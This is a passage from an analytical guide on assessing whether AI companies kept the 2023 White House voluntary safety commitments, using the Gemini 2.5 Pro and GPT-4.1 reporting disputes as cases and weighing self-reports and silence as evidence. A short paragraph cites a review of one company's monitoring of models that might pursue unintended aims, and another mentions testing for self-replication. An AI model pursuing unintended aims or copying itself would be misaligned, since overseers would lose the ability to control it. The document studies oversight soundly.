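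By May, o3 scored higher than the new Gemini version on five of the six tests for which Google reported both scores. So on the moving reading, the March version was probably within scope and the May version probably was not, although both had the same product name.

A reasonable way to apply the word "overall" is to use an index that combines many benchmarks into a single number, such as the one published by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025)* gives that version 142 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 139 to 145. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025)* gives the next version 146, with an interval of 144 to 148. The choice of index is still the reviewer's own, and some comparisons remain close, as the overlap between these two intervals shows.

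### The September comparison

The White House's September text covers a model if it is more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Each of the eight companies that signed this version therefore only needs to compare a new model with its own models. "Current" has the same two possible meanings as before.

The change extends coverage to more releases from companies behind the leaders. If Cohere releases a model that beats its own previous best but not OpenAI's, the September text covers the model, though it would be exempt under the July text on the moving reading.

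The September clause also has a loophole because it refers to models a company has "produced", whether or not it has released them. A company with a stronger unreleased model could argue that nothing it sells exceeds its most advanced model. It could put off its reports indefinitely by always keeping its best model in-house. The July clause closes this loophole, at least in its example, by comparing new models with "currently released" ones.

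The September text also drops the separate comparison for image generators. A company that makes both image and audio models has no guidance on how to judge whether a new audio model is "overall more powerful" than its best image model. A company producing its first model has no earlier one to compare it with.

Wang and colleagues avoided most of these problems by scoring each company on its flagship model as of 31 December 2024, while acknowledging that other models might also be within scope. They reasoned that the September text refers to each company's most advanced model and that the July text names several flagships. The choice was practical, but a flagship is not automatically within scope. Under the moving reading of the July text, a flagship weaker than its rivals on release day was exempt. Their scores do not settle either of the two disputes below, which concern models released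 in 2025, after the cut-off.

### Major, significant and public releases

Even for models within scope, the commitments cover only some releases. The companies promised red-teaming for "all major public releases of new models within scope" and reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The drafters probably didn't intend a difference between "major" and "significant". If they did, a company might have to report on a release it had no duty to test. The commitments define neither word, so the best evidence of whether a release qualifies is usually how the company presented it.

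The word "public" excludes internal use and private trials. A company can use a powerful model for its own research for months without having to report on it, although the commitment on unreleased weights applies to that model throughout. Before launching GPT-4.1 in April 2025, OpenAI let selected firms try it, including Thomson Reuters and the investment company Carlyle, and few people would call that a public release.

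Other kinds of release are less clear:

- Some models are available at first only through an API, a connection that lets developers build a model into their own software. If any developer can sign up, the release is public in the ordinary sense, and the developers' customers will use the model as well. A company could reply that it sells the API to professionals, but the sixth commitment is about people who "use or interact with" AI systems, and both groups do.
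- Companies label some releases "preview" or "experimental". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* explains that GPT-4.5 began as a research preview and that OpenAI would switch off GPT-4.5 Preview in the API on 14 July 2025. If a preview were not a release, a company could sell a model to developers for months and withdraw it without ever having released it. Who can get the model, and on what terms, is a better test than the label.
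- Fine-tuned variants are existing models that a developer has trained further, for instance for coding. Whether a variant is "new" depends on how much it differs from the original. A report on the original is of little use if the variant can do dangerous things that the original could not.
- Some improvements arrive without a new name. OpenAI said it had gradually built many of GPT-4.1's gains into the version of GPT-4o in its ChatGPT app. Users received a more capable system, but it is hard to identify a day on which anything was released.

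Google said it would publish a full safety report "once per model family". In April 2025, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, worried that Google might therefore stop reporting separately on fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the model they come from. The 2023 commitment is to publish "reports for all" significant releases, and one document could satisfy it if it covered every model in the family. Google has published a separate card for at least one variant, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*.

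### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions on 14 April 2025, at first only through the API (Willison 2025, *GPT-4.1*). It released GPT-4.1 without a system card. According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in the Fortune article *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks.

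That explanation doesn't quite match the July text, which OpenAI signed. The explanation compares GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's own products, as the September text does. It also relies on two models that OpenAI released on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1, so they were not yet part of the released frontier. But the July text exempts GPT-4.1 if any available model was more powerful, so OpenAI could have given a better reason for the same conclusion.

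On the fixed reading, GPT-4.1 was covered. OpenAI says on its launch page that the model outperforms GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, "across the board". GPT-4.1 scored 54.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified against GPT-4o's 33.2, and 66.3 per cent on GPQA against 46.0. OpenAI would struggle to argue that GPT-4.1 was no more powerful than the GPT-4 of July 2023.

On the moving reading, GPT-4.1 was exempt. It beat three of OpenAI's earlier models, o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5, at repairing software. But o1 beat it on GPQA, with 75.7 per cent, and o3-mini scored 87.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics test, compared with 48.1 for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already been available for three weeks when GPT-4.1 was released, and its March version beat GPT-4.1 on every test for which Google's updated model card gives figures for both.

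GPT-4.1 was likewise better than OpenAI's own best model of September 2023 but worse than its best model of April 2025.

The other conditions would not have helped OpenAI much. Any developer could pay to use GPT-4.1, so the release was public. OpenAI could also hardly call the release insignificant. It described GPT-4.1 as "a leading model for coding" and announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 Preview in the API because GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many things for much less money.

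Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI's tests had found that GPT-4o posed some risks, though below the level at which the company would hold a model back, and that GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o. Without a separate report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. There is a fair argument that such a report would have added little, because OpenAI published a safety report on the stronger o3 and o4-mini that same week, and a weaker model should pose fewer dangers. But a model can be weaker overall and still lead in one risky skill, and GPT-4.1's strength was writing software.

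The finding for GPT-4.1 is undetermined. If the threshold is the frontier as of July 2023, OpenAI owed a report, and a launch page with no safety evaluations did not meet that obligation. If the threshold rises as the frontier advances, OpenAI did not owe a report. More disclosure about the model would not settle this, because the disagreement is over what "current" means.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Announcing the model in *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called it "our most advanced model for complex tasks" and wrote that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It debuted in first place on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between answers. Google named this version "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental" and offered it to developers in AI Studio and to Gemini Advanced subscribers.

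Within days, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, accused Google of breaking its promise to the US government. It quoted the July scope clause and concluded from Google's own benchmark claims that the model was "clearly in scope". Fortune made the same charge on 9 April in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), which reported an "apparent violation" and said the model was "almost certainly" within scope. The article described the promise as applying to models more powerful than the state of the art "at the time", which has the same two meanings as "current".

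For this model the ambiguity hardly matters:

| Comparison | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version |
|---|---|---|
| Industry frontier of July 2023 | Within scope | Within scope |
| Industry frontier on release day | Exempt | Probably within scope |
| Company's best model of September 2023 | Within scope | Within scope |
| Company's best model on release day | Exempt | Within scope |

The last two rows are only for comparison, since Google and OpenAI both signed the July text. The second row is marked "probably" because of the three tests on which Gemini trailed. Google could have cited those tests to argue that its model was not the most powerful overall, but that would have contradicted its own announcement.

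The "experimental" label is a slightly better defence. Google told Fortune that a detailed technical report would come when it made the final version of the model family fully available, which suggests that it did not consider the spring versions a full release. But the promise concerns "public releases" and doesn't mention final versions or general availability. Google also described the model as released. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, told Fortune that it had completed certain safety tests "before the model was released", which must have meant the 25 March version because there was no other.

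Google later renamed the model in a way that weakens the label further. The 16 April model card covers "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", but its benchmark results come from the March experimental version. In a footnote to the May update, Google explains that the model it had called the Preview is now "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, also describes the two as essentially the same.

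### Whether the report was late

Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". Google could point out that the sixth commitment sets no date. The companies promised to publish reports "for" their significant releases, and a report published three weeks or three months after a release is still a report for that release. On this view, the charge was premature in March and April, and Google answered it by publishing.

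Several passages in the July text count against that argument, some more strongly than others. The opening page includes publishing the assessment results in the duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", which would mean publishing them before release. But that page is only evidence of purpose, so it cannot add a deadline to the sixth commitment.

Under the commitments, reports should include the results of adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for ...". A company evaluates fitness for deployment to decide whether to deploy, so this testing has to happen before release. The phrase doesn't set a deadline for the report, but it weakens the case for a long delay, because the results already exist on release day and the company only has to write them up.

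The first sentence of the sixth commitment supports the critics more than either of these passages. In it, the companies acknowledge that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems "they use or interact with". People began using Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. A report published months later doesn't help them in the meantime, and it comes too late if a newer version has already replaced the model.

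Allowing a few weeks' delay could produce a better report, because a launch-day deadline gives the company a reason to rush its tests or write up only the easy ones. Google could have promised in 2023 to publish within a month of each release, which would have been easy to check, but it signed a commitment with no date. People normally expect a promise without a date to be kept within a reasonable time, and that is probably the best reading here. It avoids inventing a launch-day deadline while still preventing a company from postponing the report forever.

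Other companies' practice gives some idea of what timing is reasonable. Transformer contrasted Google with Anthropic, OpenAI and "even Meta", which had released system cards with their models. OpenAI released its report on o3 and o4-mini with those models, but it published the system card for Deep Research, a tool that carries out long research tasks, weeks after the tool's first release. Publishing a report a few weeks after release was therefore slower than usual, but it had happened before.

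### What Google had published, and when

The length of the delay depends on which document counts as the report. Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card listed the kinds of evaluation Google had done and gave a few results from automated tests. For example, the model's text broke Google's content rules at a rate 3.6 percentage points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The card listed the main safety limitations as refusing too often and sounding "preachy".

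This card omitted some of what the sixth commitment lists. It named tests for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, and Google promised a separate report "soon". It also had no results from human red-teaming and no discussion of the model's effects on fairness and bias. The exception for results too dangerous to publish might cover some of the missing test results, but not fairness and bias. Bankston called the document "meagre". Google could reply that reports only "should" include these items, which is weaker than "will", but a company that omits several of them still needs a reason.

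Google published fuller safety information on 28 April, TIME reported. By 9 May the card had a long section on weapons, hacking, automated AI research and deception. Google found that the model had not reached any of Google's "critical capability levels", the points where a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. But the model had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and Google was speeding up its safeguards in response. Users and governments would have wanted to know that in March. The card still had no discussion of fairness and bias. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the whole family, came out in June, and Google was still revising it that December.

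To explain the thin April card, Bankston suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests when it released the model, or had finished them and decided to withhold the results until the final release. The May card points to another possibility. Google wrote there that its evaluations of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, "gave us confidence" that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach the critical levels. Google sets each early-warning threshold well below the critical level and assumes that if one model stays under the threshold, models developed before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level. Google may therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro based on the earlier model's results and run the full set of dangerous-capability tests afterwards.

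The public evidence is incomplete and doesn't establish that Google relied on the older results. The April card said that evaluations, including the dangerous-capability tests, took place "prior to release". The May card omits that phrase and lists those tests separately, but Google may simply have rewritten the passage because the card now covered two versions of the model. Neither card gives dates for the tests. If Google did rely on the older results, that would be hard to reconcile with the first commitment, which requires red-teaming for major releases of new models, and with the phrase "fitness for deployment", which implies testing the model the company is about to deploy.

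### The British lawmakers' letter

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments over the same model. Google and others made those commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so reviewers should keep this accusation separate from judgments about the White House commitments. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the lawmakers objected to the late model card and to Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies had tested the model. PauseAI published the letter.

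The complaint about government testers could not be made under the White House text, which requires external red-teaming but does not require a company to name the testers. In Seoul, the companies promised to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models' risks. Google could therefore have broken the Seoul promise by refusing to answer and still have complied with the White House one. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

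PauseAI mentioned the White House commitments elsewhere, but claimed only that Google appeared to have violated them "at least in spirit". The letter asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, and to publish its safety evaluations on a set timetable. That definition and a timetable would also have settled most of the argument over the White House text.

### A model verdict

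A verdict on a disputed release should be specific enough for a reader who disagrees to see which step to challenge. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it could read as follows:

In the sixth commitment of the July text, Google promised to publish reports for all new significant public releases within scope. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within scope if "current industry frontier" means the frontier in July 2023, and probably also if it means the frontier in March 2025. Its release to developers and subscribers on 25 March 2025 was public and significant, despite the "experimental" label. Google published its first model card 22 days later, and after 45 days the card still did not discuss fairness and bias, which the commitment lists among the contents of a report. The finding on timing is undetermined because the clause has no date and can be read in three ways. If a report was due on release day, Google broke the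 promise. If it was due within a reasonable time, 22 days for a first report is arguable, but 45 days without one of the listed items is hard to defend. If the promise allows any amount of time, the delay did not break it. Confidence is high on the dates and on scope, and moderate that "a reasonable time" is the best reading. A dated record of Google's safety tests would not change the finding on timing, though it could change the one on red-teaming.

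## Weighing what companies say about their own compliance

A reviewer can compare Google's claims about Gemini 2.5 Pro with a dated launch announcement and several versions of a model card. Most of the commitments have no similar public records. Reviewers often have to rely solely on a company's own statements about whether it tests its models thoroughly, restricts access to their weights or warns the government about dangers, and some kinds of statements are much stronger evidence than others.

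### What each kind of evidence can prove

The kinds of evidence below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| General assurance | The company claims to comply | What the company did, if anything |
| Description of a practice | What the company says its staff do, in enough detail to compare with a clause | Whether they do it, and how well |
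| Document with results | Somebody did the work and reported an outcome | Which results the company left out |
| Confirmation by a named outside party | An event took place, as far as the outsider could see | Whatever the outsider had no access to |
| Evidence against the company's interest | A shortfall that the company had no reason to invent | Whether the clause required the missing thing |

A single document can contain both claims that outsiders can check and claims that they can't. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, mainly concerns promises made at earlier summits but addresses many of the same topics as the White House text. On security, OpenAI wrote that it had made "significant investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". This wording is close to the heading of the third commitment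 and adds nothing anyone could check. On testing, OpenAI named METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate AI models, and said that the American and British AI Safety Institutes had evaluated its o1 model. Any of these bodies could contradict OpenAI if what it said about them were false.

A company's mention of an outsider is weaker evidence than a statement from the outsider, who can also be wrong. In *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, Miller (2024) reported that Ben Buchanan, the Biden administration's special adviser for AI, said in September 2024 that companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a model card or transparency report with each major new system. Buchanan was well placed to know, but he worked for the administration that had secured the commitments. His claim also had a publicly visible exception, since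 OpenAI dates its system card for GPT-4o to August 2024, three months after the model's launch.

Miller noticed that the word "audit" did not appear in any company's account of its progress. Testing a model is different from auditing a company. METR, Apollo and the two institutes examined what OpenAI's models could do, which is good evidence that external testing took place. An auditor would instead compare the company's conduct with its promises, using its internal records.

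Companies rarely give evidence against their own interest, and when they do, it is often in response to a reporter's question. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that Meta did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company did not specifically test for this, but said that it did assess models for autonomous hacking, which might be a precursor. Self-replication is one of the five risk areas in the first commitment. Whether Meta fell short depends on whether testing a related skill counts as "significant attention" to self-replication, and on whether the commitment covered the model.

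### How far the companies' accounts match the clauses

Eight of the sixteen signatories have published material about their conduct under the commitments, according to Wang and colleagues. They single out Anthropic's tracking page for praise because it lists every voluntary commitment the company has made, alongside the actions Anthropic believes address each one. The page also shows where Anthropic's promises to several governments overlap. Wang and colleagues add that the page presents Anthropic's own view of how its actions match its promises, and does not establish that the company met any particular standard. The format is useful because critics can dispute each claimed match separately.

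In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked companies how they had met the White House commitments and a separate 2024 accord on AI and elections, and invited them to address each numbered commitment. Seven of the White House signatories replied. Their answers are published in a collection that opens with Amazon's, from Ellen Schrantz (2025). Google, OpenAI, Inflection and Palantir went through the eight commitments in order. That layout makes an answer look complete, so a reviewer has to check whether the text under each heading addresses that commitment.

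Google's account of its own compliance often did not show that it had done what the commitments required. Under information sharing, it listed signing the Seoul commitments, which is another promise and shares no information. It also listed tools it had contributed to a public research programme and its work on industry guidance, but no case of giving a government non-public information about a risk. Under the third commitment, it described its security framework and a new industry coalition. The clause specifically requires an insider-threat detection programme and limits on access to unreleased weights, but Google mentioned neither. Other Google documents may cover these points, and Wang and colleagues found one that covers access.

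OpenAI's reply in the same collection was the most detailed. Its answer on bounties gave the range of rewards, from $200 to $20,000, but other entries were padding. To show that it helps citizens understand AI, OpenAI cited case studies of how customers such as the job site Indeed and the drug company Moderna use its products. Under research on societal risks, it cited a grant programme it had announced in May 2023, two months before it signed the commitments. An older programme can fulfil a promise if it continues, but it isn't evidence that the promise changed the company's behaviour.

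Inflection organised its reply around the looser wording of the White House's announcement instead of the July text. Its statements about testing are hard to reconcile. Inflection wrote that it was "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams" in evaluating its models, which suggests that no such team was at work in January 2025. A few lines later it listed "independent audits" among the sources of its safety improvements, without naming an auditor. Two months earlier, its chief executive had told Miller that the company was continuing to work on external red-teaming. The "exploring" statement deserves the most weight because it is the least flattering to Inflection. It is not quite an admission of breach, since Inflection had said in 2023 that it commissioned outside experts, but a reviewer should ask who they were and which models they tested.

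Palantir acknowledged that it does not focus on building foundation models and said it had tried to carry out the "spirit" of the commitments. For the fifth commitment, on marking AI-made sound and images, it described tools that trace where a customer's data came from. Those tools may be useful, but they don't mark AI-made content. For the fourth, it cited a bug bounty that began in 2019 and covers all its infrastructure and software. That could include AI systems, though Palantir did not mention them in its reply.

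The remaining three companies made the comparison harder. Schrantz described Amazon's work in general terms. Her paragraph on security is mostly about protecting customers' data, whereas the third commitment is about Amazon's own model weights. Stability AI grouped its actions under the broad themes of safety, security and trust. It said it had set up an internal red-teaming programme in June 2024, nine months after signing. Microsoft wrote only about the elections accord.

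In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center rated companies on the elections accord by assuming good faith and accepting their written claims as true. It labeled its best rating "commitment met per self-report". Google received only a partial rating for a sentence about supporting media literacy, but the full rating for an answer that listed specific projects and a €25 million investment. The second answer was more informative, but the Brennan Center had confirmed neither. In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), it conceded that outsiders often could not verify reported progress, partly because the accord gave them no opportunity to audit it, and called for independent audits paid for from a common fund. Reviewers of the White House commitments would do well to copy the label, as long as "per self-report"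 stays attached whenever anyone repeats the rating.

### Two claims that Wang and colleagues rejected

Meta and Salesforce both claimed credit under some commitments, but Wang and colleagues thought the companies' evidence did not support those claims. The two disagreements are of different kinds.

Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publicly releasing documents about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted those documents towards public reporting and gave credit for information sharing only when a company shared something beyond what it had published. The July text does not state that rule, but the researchers' reading is better than Meta's. If publishing a model card were enough, the second commitment (information sharing) would add almost nothing to the sixth (public reporting). The second commitment also covers attempts to get round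 safeguards, and a company would often want to warn its competitors about those before telling the public. Meta's reading was not unreasonable, since the companies promised to work towards sharing information "among companies and governments", and both can read a public document.

Rejecting Meta's 2023 claim had little effect on its score. Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members exchange information about risks, in May 2024, and Wang and colleagues gave it the point for sharing with other companies because of that membership.

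Salesforce said it encouraged outsiders to report weaknesses through a bug bounty programme aimed at preventing "AI-powered cyber threats". Wang and colleagues gave no credit because Salesforce had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. A criminal could carry out an AI-powered attack without exploiting any flaw in those systems, for example by using a chatbot to write an email that tricks a Salesforce customer into revealing a password. A bounty against such attacks could exclude Salesforce's own models.

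Salesforce could settle that dispute by publishing the programme's rules. If the rules cover Salesforce's models, the company was right but described the programme badly. Publishing more would not settle Meta's dispute, because nobody doubted that the documents existed.

### Practices that outsiders cannot check

Some descriptions closely match a clause but can't be tested from outside. Internal red-teaming is the most common example. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises, but Wang and colleagues gave it no credit because nothing showed that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Even if Salesforce had listed those areas, outsiders could not tell how long an exercise lasted or which problems the testers found and the company left unfixed. Outsiders can attack the finished product and learn from the failures they find, but they can't tell whether the company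 missed a failure or knew about it and released the model anyway. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, told Transformer that the public knew neither the results of the companies' red-teaming nor exactly what they were testing for.

Controls on access to model weights are even harder to check, because the evidence is in the company's internal permission lists and logs. Inflection told the Brennan Center that it encrypts its weights and lets only authorised staff with extra background checks handle them. This description is specific enough to compare with the clause, but only someone with access to the systems could confirm it. A publicly known theft would be evidence of a weakness, but the absence of one is poor evidence of strong security, because a thief can copy the weights and the company may never notice.

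Small differences in wording can decide a company's score on insider-threat programmes. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic credit because it indicated in one of its security documents that it had such a programme. They gave Meta none because it stated only that it intended to introduce one. They were right to distinguish a practice from a plan, but Anthropic's credit rests on the company's own description and doesn't show that the programme would catch anyone.

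When a company says it privately shares information with the government, the government can confirm that the exchange takes place. The US AI Safety Institute itself announced its agreement with OpenAI, so the public does not have to rely on OpenAI's word that a channel existed. Most of the information exchanged is confidential. A public summary of one evaluation would show that the institute had access to one model, but not whether the company also reported an alarming result from its own tests.

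Off-the-record information can't support a public verdict, because readers can't examine it. Before sending its written answer, Stability AI asked to speak to the Brennan Center to provide what it called "off record context". Such a conversation might still help a reviewer ask better questions.

Access to a company's private records can make an assessment less favourable. Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims the company did not intend. METR published a review of that claim on 20 October 2026. After seeing material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, METR thought the company's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence had suggested. The review did not concern the White House commitments, and one case does not justify assuming that every company is hiding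 something worse. But it is a reason not to assume that a company's private records would confirm its public account.

### Relying only on what companies disclose

Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had disclosed, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fair because a company controls its own score and can raise it by publishing more. The rule also avoids bias from uneven press coverage. Journalists write far more about OpenAI than about Cohere, so a study that included press reports would find more evidence against famous companies even if all of them behaved equally well.

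The disadvantage is that the evidence comes from the party with the most to gain. A company can publish a good description of its testing, and no employee's account of what happened can lower its score. Wang and colleagues also departed from the rule in a way that let outside evidence help a company but not harm it. They cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, as the source for the forum that all sixteen companies had joined. This was sensible, because an agency is a better source on its own membership than a company is.

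The rule excludes evidence like the reports about GPT-4o's testing. Transformer relayed a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of the model in one week. A whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process," and said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary report under an international code of conduct, that it had worked with more than 100 external red-teamers before launching GPT-4o. They spoke 45 languages between them and had access to successive versions of the model for several months.

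Both accounts can be true, because the Post reported on internal testing and OpenAI described external testing, much of it on unfinished versions. Months of work by outsiders would not make up for a hurried internal check of the final model, because the first commitment covers both internal and external testing. One week of internal testing is not a breach in itself, since the commitment sets no minimum time. The whistleblower had inside knowledge and was speaking against the company, but readers can't question an anonymous source or tell which tests that person saw. The available accounts support a finding that external testing took place, but they are not enough to determine whether the internal testing was adequate. A dated log of the tests on the final version, with the date of the decision to launch, would help most.

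Counting the Post's report as evidence would probably not have changed OpenAI's score. Wang and colleagues assessed the company on o1, a later model, so evidence about GPT-4o was largely irrelevant. Excluding such a report matters more when a reviewer is judging a particular release.

Named witnesses are easier to assess than anonymous ones. Former employees can have grievances, but they also know things that companies don't publish. Miller reported that William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, testified to the Senate that AI companies were putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing. David Evan Harris, who had worked on Meta's Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams until 2023, testified that those teams no longer existed. Saunders's statement is a general judgement, so it is hard to tie to a clause. Harris's is more useful because it is specific and bears on the promise to empower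 trust and safety teams, though Meta could reply that it had moved the work elsewhere.

A better rule would keep company disclosures separate from contrary evidence. To treat companies equally, a reviewer could score each one on its own disclosures and record any contrary evidence beside the score, with its source and the company's reply. Readers could then see that a claim was disputed without having to accept an anonymous allegation as fact.

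### Saving and dating the evidence

Companies often withdraw old documents or bury them in their websites, as Wang and colleagues found when collecting them. A reviewer should therefore save a copy of every page on the day they read it, preferably in a public archive such as the Wayback Machine so that others can check it. The reviewer should also record the date printed on the page, the date of the copy and the exact sentence that supports the finding.

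Edits a company makes after publication can also be evidence. Google dropped the words "prior to release" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, a change that only someone with both versions could notice. When a page changes, the reviewer should keep the old copy, record what the company added or removed, and avoid guessing at the motive.

Bounty rules are especially worth saving. In 2024 Stein-Perlman told Transformer that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, while Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with expanding it to include them. Dated copies of the rules would show whether the programme had changed or one of the reviewers had misread it.

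A reviewer who quotes a company's figure should also give its date and source. OpenAI told the Brennan Center it had announced in May 2024 that more than 70 external experts helped assess GPT-4o, but its 2025 report to the G7 process gives a figure of more than 100. The two figures don't contradict each other, and OpenAI may have counted different groups.

Quoting the company is also safer than quoting someone else's summary of what it said. The appendix to the Brennan Center's analysis describes Google's €25 million as an investment in media literacy programmes and mentions support for the Global Fact Check Fund separately. The main analysis describes the same sum as a contribution to that fund.

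Finally, a verdict needs a cut-off date for evidence. Wang and colleagues considered evidence up to the end of 2024 and gave Stability AI no credit for internal red-teaming, because its model card did not distinguish internal from external tests. Three weeks after that cut-off, the company told the Brennan Center about its internal programme.

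## What can be inferred when a company discloses nothing

How strongly a missing document suggests a breach depends on whether the company promised to publish anything and, if it did not, on how likely it would have been to mention keeping its promise. In some cases the absence comes close to proving a breach. But a reviewer who took the gap in Stability AI's documents as proof that the company did no internal red-teaming would have been wrong, if what the company later told the Brennan Center is true.

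### Which commitments promise publication

Wang and colleagues identify only the sixth commitment as a promise to publish, but in the first commitment of the White House's July text, the companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. A system card that reports many results but doesn't say who tested the model or how could satisfy the sixth commitment and still fall short of the first.

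The study's three red-teaming indicators cover internal testing, external testing and the range of risks tested, but not whether the company published its procedures. A company scores 0 on all three if it releases a covered model and publishes nothing about its red-teaming. A reviewer should record such a company as undetermined on testing and in breach on disclosure.

The other six commitments contain no promise to publish, but a company can hardly fulfill some of them in secret. Users must be able to find a label on AI-made pictures, and a bug bounty needs publicity, which is why Wang and colleagues were surprised that eight of the sixteen companies scored 0 on bounties. By contrast, a company can restrict access to its model weights or watch for disloyal staff without outsiders noticing.

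### How much silence should count

If a company did not promise to publish, its silence is evidence of noncompliance only to the extent that companies that comply are more likely to disclose something than companies that don't. If both are equally likely to say nothing, a reviewer can't infer anything about compliance from silence.

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer thinks, before looking at any documents, that 60 of 100 companies comply with a given commitment. The reviewer therefore starts with a 60 per cent probability that any one of them complies.

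Suppose 60 of 100 companies comply with a commitment to publish a report on a covered model. Suppose also that a reviewer's search would find a report from 95 per cent of the compliers, because it occasionally misses one, and something that looks like a report from 10 per cent of the others. The search would then find nothing for 3 of the 60 compliers and 36 of the 40 others. Only 3 of those 39 companies comply, so finding nothing lowers the probability that a company complies from 60 per cent to about 8. If the search could never miss a report, the probability would fall to zero, because the company promised to publish one.

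Silence about an insider-threat programme is weak evidence that a company lacks one if few companies that have one mention it in public. Suppose 60 of 100 companies have a programme, 30 per cent of those mention it in public, and 5 per cent of the others falsely claim to have one. Then 42 companies with a programme and 38 without one are silent. The probability that a silent company has a programme is 42 in 80, or 52.5 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for all the companies.

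The general calculation is:

Belief after silence = (compliers who stay silent) ÷ (compliers who stay silent + others who stay silent)

The table adds a bug bounty, again with invented figures and the same 60 per cent starting belief.

| Practice | Compliers who would speak | Others who would speak | Belief in compliance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report on a covered model | 95% | 10% | About 8% |
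| Bug bounty that covers AI systems | 85% | 5% | About 19% |
| Insider-threat programme | 30% | 5% | About 52% |

In the last row, a disclosure changes the belief much more than silence does. Of the 20 companies that would say they have an insider-threat programme, 18 would be telling the truth, so such a statement raises the belief to 90 per cent. This assumes that the 5 per cent figure for false claims is about right, and a company's own statement is not always reliable. So even when a disclosure deserves credit, it can be unreasonable to treat the lack of one as a failure.

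A reviewer can also count the same silence too many times. The study has three indicators for weight security, and a reviewer who finds nothing on any of them might apply the insider-threat reduction three times, which would lower the belief from 60 per cent to about 38. That would be justified only if the company decided separately whether to discuss each topic. If its lawyers have told everyone not to talk about security, it will be silent on all three, and the second and third silences provide almost no further evidence.

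Apple, which had the lowest overall score (13 per cent), signed in July 2024, so it had about five months to publish anything before the study's cut-off, while every other signatory had at least fifteen. Apple's silence would be somewhat weaker evidence than the same silence from Adobe, because a company that was doing the work might not have written it up yet.

### The case of model weights

Model-weight security had the lowest average score of any commitment in the study, at 17 per cent. According to the main text, eleven of the sixteen companies scored 0: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. (The study's detailed scoring treats Palantir differently, which also affects the average.)

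Wang and colleagues accept that security is a reason to say little, but they argue that the silent companies could probably say more, because at least one company met each of the three indicators. Anthropic disclosed an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls.

Anthropic could reveal that it had an insider-threat programme without explaining how to evade it, which is a good answer to a company that says it can disclose nothing at all. But this doesn't show that the silent companies lacked such programmes. Only one company in sixteen received credit for one, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether the others had none or whether several had one and didn't mention it. If all sixteen had programmes, silence would be nearly worthless as evidence, because fifteen of the sixteen companies that complied would have said nothing.

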